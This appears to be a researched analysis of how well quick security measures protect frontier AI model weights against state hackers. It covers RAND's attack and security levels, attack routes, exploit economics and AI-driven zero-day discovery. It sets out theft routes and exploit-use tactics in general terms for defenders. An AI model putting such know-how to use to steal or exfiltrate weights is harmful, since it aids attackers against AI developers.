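# Do quick security measures protect AI model weights against top-tier state attackers?

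## The attackers, the measures and the disagreement

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine what it can do. The largest models' weights take up terabytes. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model without its developer's limits. Companies that sell access to their best models therefore keep the weights on servers they control, and customers only send questions and get answers. Weight security means stopping anyone else from copying the weights.

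An AI company can put some protections in place within about a year, using products, staff and buildings it already has. Other protections need new chips, purpose-built data centres and deep staff vetting, and take several years. Security specialists disagree about how well the quick measures protect model weights against the world's best state hacking services.

### What a thief gains, and why the company cannot take it back

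Most of the debate's vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by RAND, an American research organisation. The study focuses on the weights because this one set of files holds the results of all the expensive work of building a model. To rebuild a leading model from scratch, a rival needs the training data, the engineering techniques and a great deal of computing power. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which is the plan for how the weights fit together, and enough computing power to run the model. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that rate, $78 million would pay for more than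 15 trillion tokens of output.

The size of the weight files helps the defender a little, because an engineer can memorize an architecture but not terabytes of numbers.

Theft is also permanent, for reasons the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives when discussing models whose developers publish the weights on purpose. A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix a flaw for every user at once, watch for abuse and close accounts. It can do none of this for a copy outside its control. Hosting sites can delete public copies, which stops casual users, but anyone who has saved the files can post them again or run them privately. A short round of further training can also remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. A spy service would have no reason to post its copy, so there would be no public file to delete. A company can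 make a stolen password useless by issuing a new one, but it cannot do this for stolen weights, so the defence has to work before the copying is complete.

### Ranking operations instead of countries

RAND sorts attacks into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and matches each with a security level, SL1 to SL5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the attack definitions unchanged and applies them to the theft of research know-how. The figures are upper limits for each level.

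| Attack level | People and time | Budget | Typical case | Goal of the matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist | SL1: likely thwarts amateurs |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | SL2: likely thwarts most such efforts |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | $1 million | Crime syndicate, industrial spy, disgruntled employee | SL3: likely thwarts syndicates and insiders |
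| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year | $10 million | Standard operation by a leading state service | SL4: likely thwarts most standard state operations |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | SL5: might plausibly thwart most top-priority operations |

In this scheme, an insider is someone with legitimate access who steals. Attackers at the two state levels also have advantages that money does not buy quickly: legal cover, the power to intercept communications and, at OC5, access the state has built up over decades.

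The levels rank operations, not countries. A leading cyber power can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. (For scale, RAND cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011.) The same agency therefore runs both kinds, with the same staff and existing tools, and the kind an AI company faces depends on how badly the state wants its model. Whether a measure would stop China or the NSA has no single answer, because it might spoil a standard operation but barely delay a top-priority one with ten times the people and a hundred times the money.

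A company can also move up the list without doing anything differently. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, expect attackers to be most interested in a lab that is close to automating AI research, because a rival state would want either to have a model that can do this or to deny it to others.

RAND's scales draw on interviews with 32 experts: six security specialists from national security agencies, six from the security industry, fourteen senior people at frontier AI companies (those building the most capable models), four independent AI experts who used to work at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. RAND listed 38 routes to the weights and asked the experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each was for an operation at each attack level against an average technology company with ordinary defences. It then circulated draft scores,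 held workshops and settled on scores that roughly matched the middle of the experts' opinions, overruling experts only where known attacks contradicted them. When a route scored above 1 for an attack level, RAND added the countermeasures to the matching security level. It adjusted the lists after further rounds of comment.

The scales are based on careful expert judgement. RAND did not test them by building an SL4 system and having a hundred people attack it for a year. Each security level is an outcome, and its benchmark is the list of measures that experts thought were the minimum for reaching that outcome, so a company can complete the list and still fall short of the level.

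Because the goal for SL4 is to defeat only "most" such operations, a state could still succeed by trying repeatedly. Suppose an SL4 system defeats nine out of ten standard state operations. If a state makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real attempts would not be fully independent, since both sides learn from a failure, but a service that can run a hundred such operations a year can try the same target again.

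### Measures that take months and measures that take years

RAND (2024) opens with a short list of urgent priorities, most of which it thinks a company could achieve "within about a year" if it gave them priority. The detailed benchmarks fill in what they involve. The main quick measures are these:

- Keep fewer copies of the weights, all on a small number of central, monitored servers. Every forgotten copy on a research machine is another target, and the other controls can only guard copies that the security team knows about.
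- Cut the number of people with access. Each of them is someone whom a foreign service can bribe, threaten or impersonate.
- Require a physical security key at login, so that a stolen password is not enough by itself.
- Require a second person's approval for sensitive actions, so that one corrupt employee or one hijacked account cannot act alone.
- Let staff work with the weights only through a narrow software interface. A researcher can run or adjust the model through it but gets no simple way to copy the files.
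- Log every sensitive action, and have both people and software look through the logs for odd behaviour.
- Plant decoy systems, which no honest employee has any reason to touch. A visit to one is a strong sign of an intruder.
- Hire outside specialists to attack the system as a real adversary would, with knowledge of its design and with some of them playing insiders. The trade calls this red-teaming.

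RAND places all of these measures in its benchmarks for SL2 and SL3. On RAND's scale, a company that implemented them all well would have the level of defence meant for use against crime syndicates and insiders. That is one level below the defence needed against a standard state operation and two below that needed against a top-priority one.

A measure's security level does not always match how long it takes to implement, however. Banning phones and other devices near the machines that hold the weights belongs to SL4, but a company could do it next week. Confidential computing is the opposite case. It is a hardware feature that keeps data encrypted in memory while the chip works on it, so an attacker who controls the rest of the machine still cannot read it. RAND puts it on the urgent list but acknowledges that it is harder than the other measures, and in mid-2024 judged it not ready for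 production. Commercial AI chips now include a version. Thiergart and colleagues note that the protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on a secure area in the host computer's main processor, and that commercial designs do not try to resist an attacker with physical access to the hardware. A company can buy some confidential computing today, but a version that would seriously hinder a state attacker needs new chips.

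The fullest source on the slow measures is the same draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues. They write for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that brings together security staff from AI labs, government specialists and data-centre operators. The standard's first version covers only requirements that "cannot be retrofitted on short notice", which a lab has to start on now if it wants SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

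One such requirement concerns buildings. The draft adapts the construction rules that American intelligence agencies use for rooms holding their secrets, including double-door entrances that admit one person at a time and shielding to stop outsiders from reading stray electromagnetic signals. The buildings would house a network with no connection to the outside world, containing more isolated "weight enclaves", each confined to one site. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is meant to keep the weights in even if every other control fails. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks, and the drafters concede that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

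Chips take longest to influence. The draft calls for AI processors that hold their own keys, deny the host computer access, encrypt traffic between chips and resist tampering. Manufacturers need years to develop such features, and a lab cannot add them later if it has not joined the discussion while the design is open. Five-tier staff vetting needs investigators, continuous monitoring and legal groundwork. Securing the supply chain requires approved manufacturers and physical inspection of parts.

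RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* shows how far a purpose-built facility departs from a normal one. It describes a design for sites that only run finished models, with links that can physically carry data in only one direction and critical components that engineers have mathematically proved correct. This design limits connectivity and prevents operators from freely changing the software.

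Slow measures are not certain to work. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help, whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a top state service, and whether software can reliably catch malicious content hidden in incoming data. In 2024, RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" and guessed that the missing pieces might take five years, which also points to 2029.

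Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction in a short box on weight security. They write that some improvements could come relatively quickly with coordinated effort, while securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years. They do not list the quick improvements or say how well these would protect a company against a state, but they note research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

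### Where the experts part ways

RAND's interviews are the best available record of that disagreement. The experts largely agreed about what weak attackers (OC1 to OC3) can do and what SL1 and SL2 require. They disagreed about details of SL3, such as whether to add or remove a few measures, but their disagreement about SL4 and SL5 was fundamental. Some experts held that the SL3 benchmark would already secure the weights against every attacker, including states, while others held that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. RAND doesn't report how many experts held each view.

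RAND's scoring is hard to reconcile with the optimists' view that quick measures provide nearly all the protection needed and that special buildings and chips are not essential. That view requires the few guarded points that stop a criminal gang to also stop a state, despite its greater resources. But RAND rates eight of the 38 attack routes as likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 operations and feasible for one or both of the state levels. The SL3 benchmark contains few measures aimed at those eight routes because it was designed to stop attackers who likely cannot use them.

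If the pessimists are right that nothing can seriously hinder an OC5 operation, then the slow measures also fail against it, and a company gains nothing against such an attacker by waiting for them. Anyone who wants to dismiss quick measures in favour of slow ones therefore needs a middle position, in which SL3 fails against top states but SL5 mostly succeeds. The pessimists' claim also concerns only OC5, so one can accept it and still think that quick measures stop many of the standard operations that leading services run every week.

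RAND takes a middle position. It says that off-the-shelf products and standard practice cannot currently defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, but it also calls its one-year list critical. These claims are consistent if quick measures are worth having for some reason other than stopping the best attackers outright. RAND gives at least one such reason, which is that many stronger controls depend on them. For example, a bandwidth limit around the central servers achieves little while other copies of the weights are stored elsewhere.

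Experts who agree about criminal attackers differ greatly about state attackers, partly because few of them have seen the same evidence. Their opinions varied little on ordinary digital break-ins but widely on physical intrusion, supply-chain tampering and the recruitment of staff. They varied most on side-channel attacks, which read secrets from a machine's power use, timing or emissions, and on large stocks of zero-days, which are software flaws the maker does not yet know about. States keep quiet about both, so an expert with a career in government may know of operations that a company's head of security has never heard of, and may be unable to describe them.

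The experts also agreed more readily on which measures belonged in a benchmark than on which ones contributed most to security. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Cutting access is one of the quick measures, and RAND describes it as one of the most contested issues in the study. RAND suggests that a narrow interface to the weights would ease the conflict, because researchers could keep working with the model without being able to copy it.

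### The public record on stolen weights

Evidence from real thefts would settle some of this disagreement, but very few are publicly known. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered. It cites press reports about a language model from Meta in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. RAND describes both as leaks and attributes neither to a state. Bengio and colleagues, who treat theft separately from deliberate release, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

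That statement now needs an update. In October 2026 intruders twice broke into Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Fireworks discovered the first break-in on 6 October. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators blamed a well-known criminal group that works for money. On 24 October intruders got in again, this time through a cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines. According to *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), the company's November notice listed incomplete model weights among the customer data that the intruders had accessed. Its first notice had reported no unauthorised access to customers' models, but it came before the second break-in and may have been accurate at the time.

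A company has now publicly confirmed unauthorised access to partial model weights. The case is weak evidence about top-tier states because the known culprits were criminals, the weights were incomplete and belonged to customers, and Fireworks is not a frontier lab. It does show the kind of weakness that quick measures address, since the attackers got in through misused internal credentials in the first breach and through a supplier's machines in the second. No public source confirms that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model.

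States and their companies can also copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means putting many questions to the model and training another one on the answers. In September 2026 three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, accused six China-based AI firms of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026) mentions an allegation that the Chinese government may have known. RAND includes distillation among its 38 routes, in a group of attacks specific to AI, but it doesn't involve taking the weight files, so most of the quick measures listed above would not prevent it. The episode is evidence of strong demand for American models, but not of how well anyone guards the files.

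The lack of a confirmed state theft should not reassure a lab much. RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay hidden for years, and many of its national security interviewees said that the public never hears of the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew about. As an invented example, suppose that someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has already stolen a frontier model, and a 90% chance that such a theft would still be secret today. The lack of a confirmed theft should then lower their 20% estimate only to about 18%.

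Evidence about state attackers therefore has to come mostly from other targets. RAND names several that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security, including Google, Microsoft, Iran's nuclear programme and more than one American intelligence agency.

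## Whether quick measures raise the price of a state operation

RAND does not expect its one-year list to keep out a determined state, but the list could still help by making the theft more expensive. A service that could get the weights might then decide to spend its effort on something else. "Expensive" can mean several things here, because a state operation uses up more than one kind of resource:

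- It uses money, mostly to pay the people who work on it.
- It uses tools that can wear out. If a service breaks into a lab with a zero-day and the lab's staff notice, the software's maker will fix the flaw, and the service may lose it for every other target too.
- It may use one of the state's few top-priority operations. A state that gives one to an AI lab cannot give it to, say, a rival's submarine programme.

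Higher costs alone are unlikely to deter a leading state. If quick measures doubled RAND's $10 million ceiling for a standard state operation, the state would still pay about a quarter of the estimated cost of training GPT-4.

### What the state has already paid for

Security teams often judge a defence by what it would cost an attacker to get past it. They might estimate that a working attack on the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, and assume that any attacker must spend that much. RAND objects that this is the cost for an attacker who starts with nothing. A leading state service probably already has an attack on Chrome, along with the servers, malware and trained operators, and it built this capability to use many times. Its marginal cost, the cost of attacking one more target, is much lower.

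RAND's budget figures are consistent with this. The $10 million comes to $100,000 per person for 100 people working for a year. That might cover salaries, but it leaves little for buying exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), so the service has to supply most of its own.

Real prices also suggest that hacking contractors reuse their tools. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) cites figures for i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor whose files leaked in 2024. The firm's price for compromising Vietnam's economy ministry was roughly $55,000, and an American indictment put its price for a single email account at $10,000 to $75,000. Those prices are too low to cover developing new zero-days for each job. A lab's weight servers are presumably much harder to reach than a ministry's network, so the prices are better evidence of tool reuse than of what stealing the weights would cost.

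A state still has to pay for upkeep on exploits it has already bought, because any software update can break one and somebody has to keep testing and repairing it. Ellis illustrates this with a $7 million exploit that needs $200,000 of work a month. At that rate, upkeep exceeds the purchase price in about three years. But the state pays the same upkeep whether it attacks one lab or fifty companies, so the objection about marginal cost still holds.

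### Using a tool can mean losing it

The better reply, which RAND also makes, is that the tools are scarce. An intelligence service could use a flaw in widely used software in many operations, but each use risks exposing it. RAND cites its own 2017 study, which found a median of five years between an exploit developer's discovery of a zero-day and an outsider's. A service that exposes one early may lose years of access to other targets. Ellis argues that an exposed exploit is worth less than nothing, since investigators can use it to learn the service's methods and identify the attacker.

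The expected cost of using an exploit depends on the chance that somebody notices, and several quick measures raise that chance. Suppose, for illustration, that a service would have to spend $3 million to replace an exploit. On a badly monitored network, each use has a 2% chance of exposing it, for an expected loss of $60,000. Good logs, alerts and decoys raise the chance to 30% and the expected loss to $900,000, though they make the break-in itself no harder. Extra layers of defence add to the expected loss, because the service may have to risk several exploits at once. Stuxnet, the attack on Iran's nuclear programme, used at least four zero-days, and spies used four against the iPhones of staff at the security company Kaspersky.

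This reply is weaker against China than against the United States. DeSombre Bernsen (2025), in *Crash (exploit) and burn*, compared how the two countries acquire exploits, partly through interviews with about thirty people from the trade and from government. American buyers value stealth very highly. China uses each exploit for longer, continuing after the flaw is public (when it is called an n-day) against targets that have not installed the fix. Ellis describes elite Chinese teams using a flaw first and then passing it to less skilled ones. In 2021 one Chinese group was exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's Exchange mail software two days before Microsoft learned of it, and others began mass attacks within a day of the public fix.

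China can also replace the exploitable flaws it loses. Its rules require newly found flaws to be reported to a government ministry within 48 hours, and Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* concludes that the country's laws, competitions and contractors probably sustain one of the world's largest reserves of them. An intelligence service with access to that reserve could give up a few flaws to steal a frontier model.

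### Zero-days became cheaper to find in 2026

The argument from scarcity also depends on zero-days being hard to find. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that it could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser.

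They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, asked the model in a short prompt to look for a vulnerability, and assigned different copies of it to different files. Another copy then checked each report. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. Mythos Preview was also much better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at turning flaws into attacks. It produced 181 working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, while Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. Epoch AI, a research group, gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks to check Anthropic's claims and also found a major advance in exploit development.

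Many of these flaws would not help someone steal weights. The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine, which doesn't help with copying files. Another flaw was in software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, and a thief might well want to cross that boundary. Mythos Preview found this flaw but could not build a working exploit.

Ordinary attackers can now do some of this too. In *The falling cost of a hack*, Xint, a company that sells automated security testing, tried seven generally available models on a critical flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Models could not find the flaw in May 2026, but one found it for $43 in July, and another run found it for about $4 in September. These figures understate the cost of a real search, because Xint knew there was something to find. Carlini and colleagues make the same point about their OpenBSD flaw. The successful run cost under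 $50, but nobody could have known in advance which of the thousand runs would succeed. The $20,000 cost of the whole search is a better guide, and it is still tiny compared with the budget of a standard state operation.

The effect on the price of a finished exploit is less clear. In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Vlcek argues that prices have held up because buyers pay for exclusivity. A flaw keeps its value while only one party knows about it, but soon becomes worthless if any public model can find it. He cites brokers' top offers, which rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to between $7 million and $9 million today. Vlcek's company sells AI tools for finding flaws, so he has an interest in this conclusion. His argument is plausible, but the prices do not show what effect AI had in 2026, because Ellis lists the same $7 million and $9 million offers from a broker's 2024 programme.

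Brokers' lists are poor evidence of what exploits sell for. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) classes them as offers, not confirmed sales, and Ellis contrasts an advertised ceiling of $20 million with a case in which exploits sold for about $162,000 each. The highest offers are also for attacks on phones. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter*, which surveyed public lists as of early 2026, found much lower prices for flaws in edge devices, the firewalls and remote-access boxes that connect a company to the internet. Such flaws are a more obvious way into a lab's network than a $9 million phone exploit.

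AI also shortens the useful life of a zero-day. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026), written for Margin Research, a security firm that knows the offensive market, uses "half-day" for a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about yet, but that someone will probably find soon because people are searching the software so thoroughly with AI models. Intelligence services will have to replace such flaws more often, which raises their costs, but they also have less reason to save them. Using a flaw that would have lasted five years may sacrifice five years of access elsewhere, while using one that would have been gone in six months anyway sacrifices six months at most. The threat of losing a tool is therefore a weaker deterrent than it was when RAND wrote in 2024.

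### What cheap flaws mean for a lab that patches

Defenders can use the same models, and so far the results are mixed. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports figures from Google's threat researchers for January 2025 to August 2026. Monthly disclosures of new flaws more than doubled during 2026, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. The researchers saw attackers exploit only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed that year. But the number of flaws under attack grew from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, or from about 11 a month to 18. Zero-days accounted for about three of those seven extra flaws a month, rising from 8 to 11. The other four or so were n-days, for which a fix may have been available.

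AI probably helps attackers exploit already disclosed flaws (n-days), because a fix shows them where the flaw was. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview could turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working exploit in hours, which used to take weeks. In early 2026 an AI agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of disclosure and five more within seven. A company that updated its software monthly would have been exposed to all six. The BeyondTrust software is itself a security tool, used to control privileged access, so a lab that buys such tools also has to patch them quickly.

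There is evidence that defenders have gained more from AI than attackers so far, according to a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck quoted in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). But the public record is not a reliable guide to what state services are doing. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* reports that state-backed groups from China, North Korea and Russia are using AI to look for flaws. The exploit in the headline belonged to criminals, and Google found it before they could launch their planned mass attack.

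In 2024 RAND put the ability to discover zero-days on its SL4 list, reserving it for security teams facing standard state operations. It has since become a quick measure for frontier labs. A lab can now use its own models to search the software around its weights for tens of thousands of dollars, and fix the code it controls within days. It still depends on suppliers to fix the rest. As of April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found, according to Carlini and colleagues. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, but accept that attackers could have the advantage for a while.

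The price of a zero-day to a state has probably fallen for now, but a lab can raise it again by finding and fixing flaws faster than its suppliers' other customers do. This will affect a state with a large reserve of exploits less than one with two or three.

### When the state has to use a top-priority operation

If standard operations keep failing, a state that still wants the weights has to use a top-priority operation, which it then can't use against another target.

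It is doubtful that even the slow measures would stop such an operation. A hopeful view is that a lab at SL5 would have an 80 to 90% chance of keeping its weights for two years against one of China's three highest-priority cyber attacks of the year. A more pessimistic view is that no security measures could give a file in daily use an 80% chance of staying secure for two years. On this view, RAND's list omits many standard spying techniques, and companies would never accept its rules on isolation and supply chains, but would adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. Part of this disagreement, but not all of it, is over the meaning of "top priority". A theft that the state considered as important as the regime's survival would get far more resources than one that was only its spy agencies' top priority, and SL5 is meant to stop only the second kind.

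An 80% chance of lasting two years is a demanding target for the lab. If a state made one independent top-priority attempt a year, each attempt would have to fail about 89% of the time to meet it. If each attempt instead succeeded 60% of the time, the lab's chance would be 16%.

Quick measures can be very useful even if they do nothing against a big, top-priority state operation, provided that the state is unlikely to launch one. In an invented example, a lab faces five independent standard operations in an ordinary year, each with a 10% chance of success, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). Quick measures cut each operation's chance of success to 2% and the combined chance to 10%. If the state makes the lab a top priority, it instead launches one big operation, which has a 60% chance of success with or without the measures.

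| Chance that the lab is a top priority | Yearly theft risk before hardening | Yearly theft risk after hardening |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 15% |
| 50% | 50% | 35% |
| 90% | 58% | 55% |

The same measures reduce risk by about 28 percentage points in the top row and three in the bottom row. People who agree about every technical fact could still disagree about whether the measures are worth much, depending on whether they think states already treat the labs as high-priority targets.

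In the example, the state's priorities are fixed, but hardening might change them. A service that used to get what it wanted with little effort could escalate after failing. In the top row, hardening would make the lab more likely to lose its weights only if it raised the chance of a top-priority operation from 10% to more than about 66%, which would be a drastic reaction. If that chance is already 50%, a smaller rise, to more than about 81%, would leave the lab worse off.

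### Whether hardening works on standard operations at all

The benefit in the example comes entirely from cutting the success rate of standard state operations from 10% to 2%, but most of the quick measures are below SL4, so they weren't designed to do that. If hardening cut the success rate only to 8%, the risk in the top row would fall from 43% to 37%.

RAND gives a reason to expect quick measures to have a small effect. In its account, monitoring software and a modest number of defensive layers can stop an attacker who has two zero-days, but one who has fifty can often get around them, partly by attacking the monitoring itself. This is why the SL3 benchmark requires two independent security layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight.

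Some invented numbers show how much the size of the stock matters. Suppose that an attacker needs a suitable exploit for each layer. One with a small stock has a 20% chance of holding the right one for any given layer, and gets through two layers 4% of the time. One with a large stock has a 90% chance per layer, and gets through two layers 81% of the time, four layers 66% and eight layers 43%. Two layers that nearly shut out a criminal gang would then do little against a state. (Real layers share software and staff, so an attacker would often do better than this.)

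However, state hackers do not always use their best tools. RAND cites Google Cloud's finding that state actors consistently exploit weak passwords. Physical security keys guard against this, although a state may have another way in. RAND also tells designers of SL3 systems to assume that attackers may have zero-days or inside access. Because SL3 measures are built on that assumption, some reduction seems likely for a standard state operation, but a fall from 10% to 2% is optimistic. Frontier labs may already have some of the benefit, since many of RAND's experts thought that organisations had adopted many of the lower-level measures by 2024.

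### How highly states rank the labs

The evidence on how highly states rank AI labs as targets is indirect. The distillation that American agencies described in September 2026 is weak evidence, because distillation takes far fewer resources than a top-priority operation and the accused were companies. Distillation might even lower the labs' ranking, if questioning a model gets a state most of what it wants. Thiergart and colleagues expect states' interest to peak when a lab is close to automating AI research, but that is a forecast of how states will reason.

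Mythos Preview is a more specific reason to expect states to rank model weights highly as a target. DeSombre Bernsen describes zero-days as a strategic resource for both the United States and China, and reports that since 2016 China has been turning East Asia's exploit market into a supplier for its military and intelligence services. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities after about a month of testing. A hacking service that stole the weights of such a model could search for flaws without the developer watching, and could soon have many more zero-days than it used in the theft. The fear of losing a tool would therefore hardly deter it from stealing the weights.

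A model becomes less attractive to steal as other models catch up. A state has little reason to run a top-priority operation to steal a model if one it already has can find the same flaws. A lab therefore probably rises in a state's ranking of targets when it trains a model with abilities that nobody else can get, and falls over the following months. During those months the lab may be close to the bottom row of the table, where quick measures reduce the risk by only three points even under optimistic assumptions.

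## Closing some routes while others stay open

The calculations so far gave each state operation a single chance of success. In practice a hacking service can go after the same files in several ways, and a lab that blocks one of them may only change which one the service picks. This is the weakest-link argument against quick measures. It has three premises:

1. Many separate routes lead to the weights, and a defence on one route does nothing on the others.
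2. A top state service can use any of them.
3. Quick measures close only some of them.

If all three hold, a state that finds one route blocked will take another, and the chance of theft will hardly fall.

### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND's 38 routes fall into nine categories. The last column lists the quick measures that help most with each.

| Category | Routes | Example | Most relevant quick measures |
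|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a known flaw that the company has not patched | Prompt updates |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Guessing or stealing a password | Physical security keys |
| Undermining the login system itself | 4 | A backdoor in a login product | Second-person approval, in part |
| Going around the main defences | 3 | A forgotten, less secure copy of the weights | Fewer copies, all in central storage |
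| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Malicious code in machine-learning software | Limits on queries, for some of the five |
| Hard-to-reach data and networks | 3 | Reading secrets from stray signals | Encrypted traffic, no phones near the machines |
| Physical access | 7 | A planted USB device | Guards, searches for devices |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with a supplier's product | Reviews of suppliers |
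| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery or extortion | Fewer people with access, second-person approval |

Every category of attack has at least one quick measure aimed at it, but some of these measures are much stronger than others. For example, a physical security key defeats most password theft, while a review of a supplier's security is unlikely to uncover a backdoor that a state has hidden in the supplier's product.

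RAND agrees with much of the first premise. It warns that extra spending on one category does not make up for a gap in another, such as a forgotten copy of the weights. Any lab that stops at SL3 has this kind of gap, because it leaves open the eight routes that only state operations are likely to manage.

The supply chain may be the hardest gap to close quickly. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND study, describes machine-learning software as less secure than other software. It depends on a lot of third-party code, and some of its makers warn in the documentation that it is not meant for secure settings. Nevo adds that usually nobody audits the firmware (the built-in software) of AI chips.

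However, the list overstates how many complete routes a thief has. RAND counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other attacks had to follow. For example, a guessed password may get a thief only as far as the office network. Many of the 38 attacks are therefore steps that a thief has to combine, and a lab that blocks a step common to many combinations closes several routes at once.

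A state will also not use every route available to it. The list includes armed break-ins and military takeover, which a foreign service is very unlikely to try at an American data centre. Pushing a service from hacking to bribery also has some value, because the service may be unwilling to take the extra risk. A hacker can work from an office in Beijing, but an officer who recruits an employee may have to travel to San Francisco and risk arrest.

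### Parallel routes and successive layers

The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, uses city walls to show how the parts of a defence can combine. If a city has one wall of uneven height, its safety depends on the lowest point, and raising any other stretch achieves nothing. If it has several walls, only the highest one matters. (In his remaining case, safety depends on the builders' combined effort.)

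An attacker needs only one route to the weights, but has to get past every layer of defence along that route.

Suppose a state service can attack through software, an insider or a supplier, with a 60%, 50% and 40% chance of success respectively. If the attempts are independent, a service that tries all three fails 12% of the time (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6), so it gets the weights 88% of the time. The table compares three ways of improving the defence, using invented numbers.

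| Defence | Software | Insider | Supplier | Risk if the service tries all three | Risk if it tries only the best one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 60% | 50% | 40% | 88% | 60% |
| Software route nearly closed | 10% | 50% | 40% | 73% | 50% |
| Insider route nearly closed | 60% | 10% | 40% | 78% | 60% |
| All three halved | 30% | 25% | 20% | 58% | 30% |

Nearly closing the software route lowers the overall risk by just 15 points, or by 10 if the service uses only its best route. Nearly closing the insider route does not reduce the risk from a service that would have used software anyway. Modest progress on every route lowers the risk more than nearly closing one, whether or not the service uses only its best route.

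The quick measures may matter more later, by the same arithmetic. Suppose slow measures eventually bring the insider and supplier routes down to 5% each. Nearly closing the software route would then lower the overall risk by 45 points, from 64% to 19%, instead of by 15. But a lab that put off the quick measures until the slow ones were nearly ready would give up the 15-point reduction in the meantime. The weakest-link argument is a good reason not to rely on quick measures alone, but it gives labs little reason to skip them.

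Layers work differently, because each one multiplies the difficulty of theft. RAND requires two to eight independent layers from SL3 upwards, and a layer counts as independent only if the security team believes it would hold even after an attacker had completely defeated all the others. Testers have to attack each layer separately, and if one fails, they treat the whole system as having failed.

Two firewalls that share an administrator's account would not meet this definition. An attacker with a 30% chance of getting past each of two independent layers has a 9% chance of getting past both. If the attacker instead has a 30% chance of stealing a single login that opens both, the second layer adds nothing against that attack.

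A security layer also protects only the routes that pass through it. An employee with permission to copy the weights does not have to break through any firewalls, so a lab with four excellent layers against hackers could still have no protection against bribery.

### Fixing one weakness after another

When British banks replaced signatures with PINs, criminals quickly changed routes. Card fraud in shops fell, but fraud at foreign cash machines and in purchases made without the card present rose sharply. Böhme and Moore (2010) use this case to illustrate a model they call the iterated weakest link.

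In the model, a defender faces many possible attacks and can buy a defence against each. The attacker knows what every attack costs, picks the cheapest one still open, and goes ahead only if the attack is profitable. The defender has only a rough idea of which attacks are cheap. The game runs in rounds, so a defender who is attacked learns which open attack was cheapest and can defend against it before the next round.

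Their main example has 25 possible attacks. The cheapest is expected to cost the attacker $15,000, and each of the others $1,000 more than the one before. The asset is worth $1 million, and a successful attack costs the defender $25,000. A defender who knows all the costs should block the 11 cheapest attacks and ignore the other 14. This makes sense if the attacker gains what the defender loses, because the twelfth attack would cost $26,000 and gain only $25,000.

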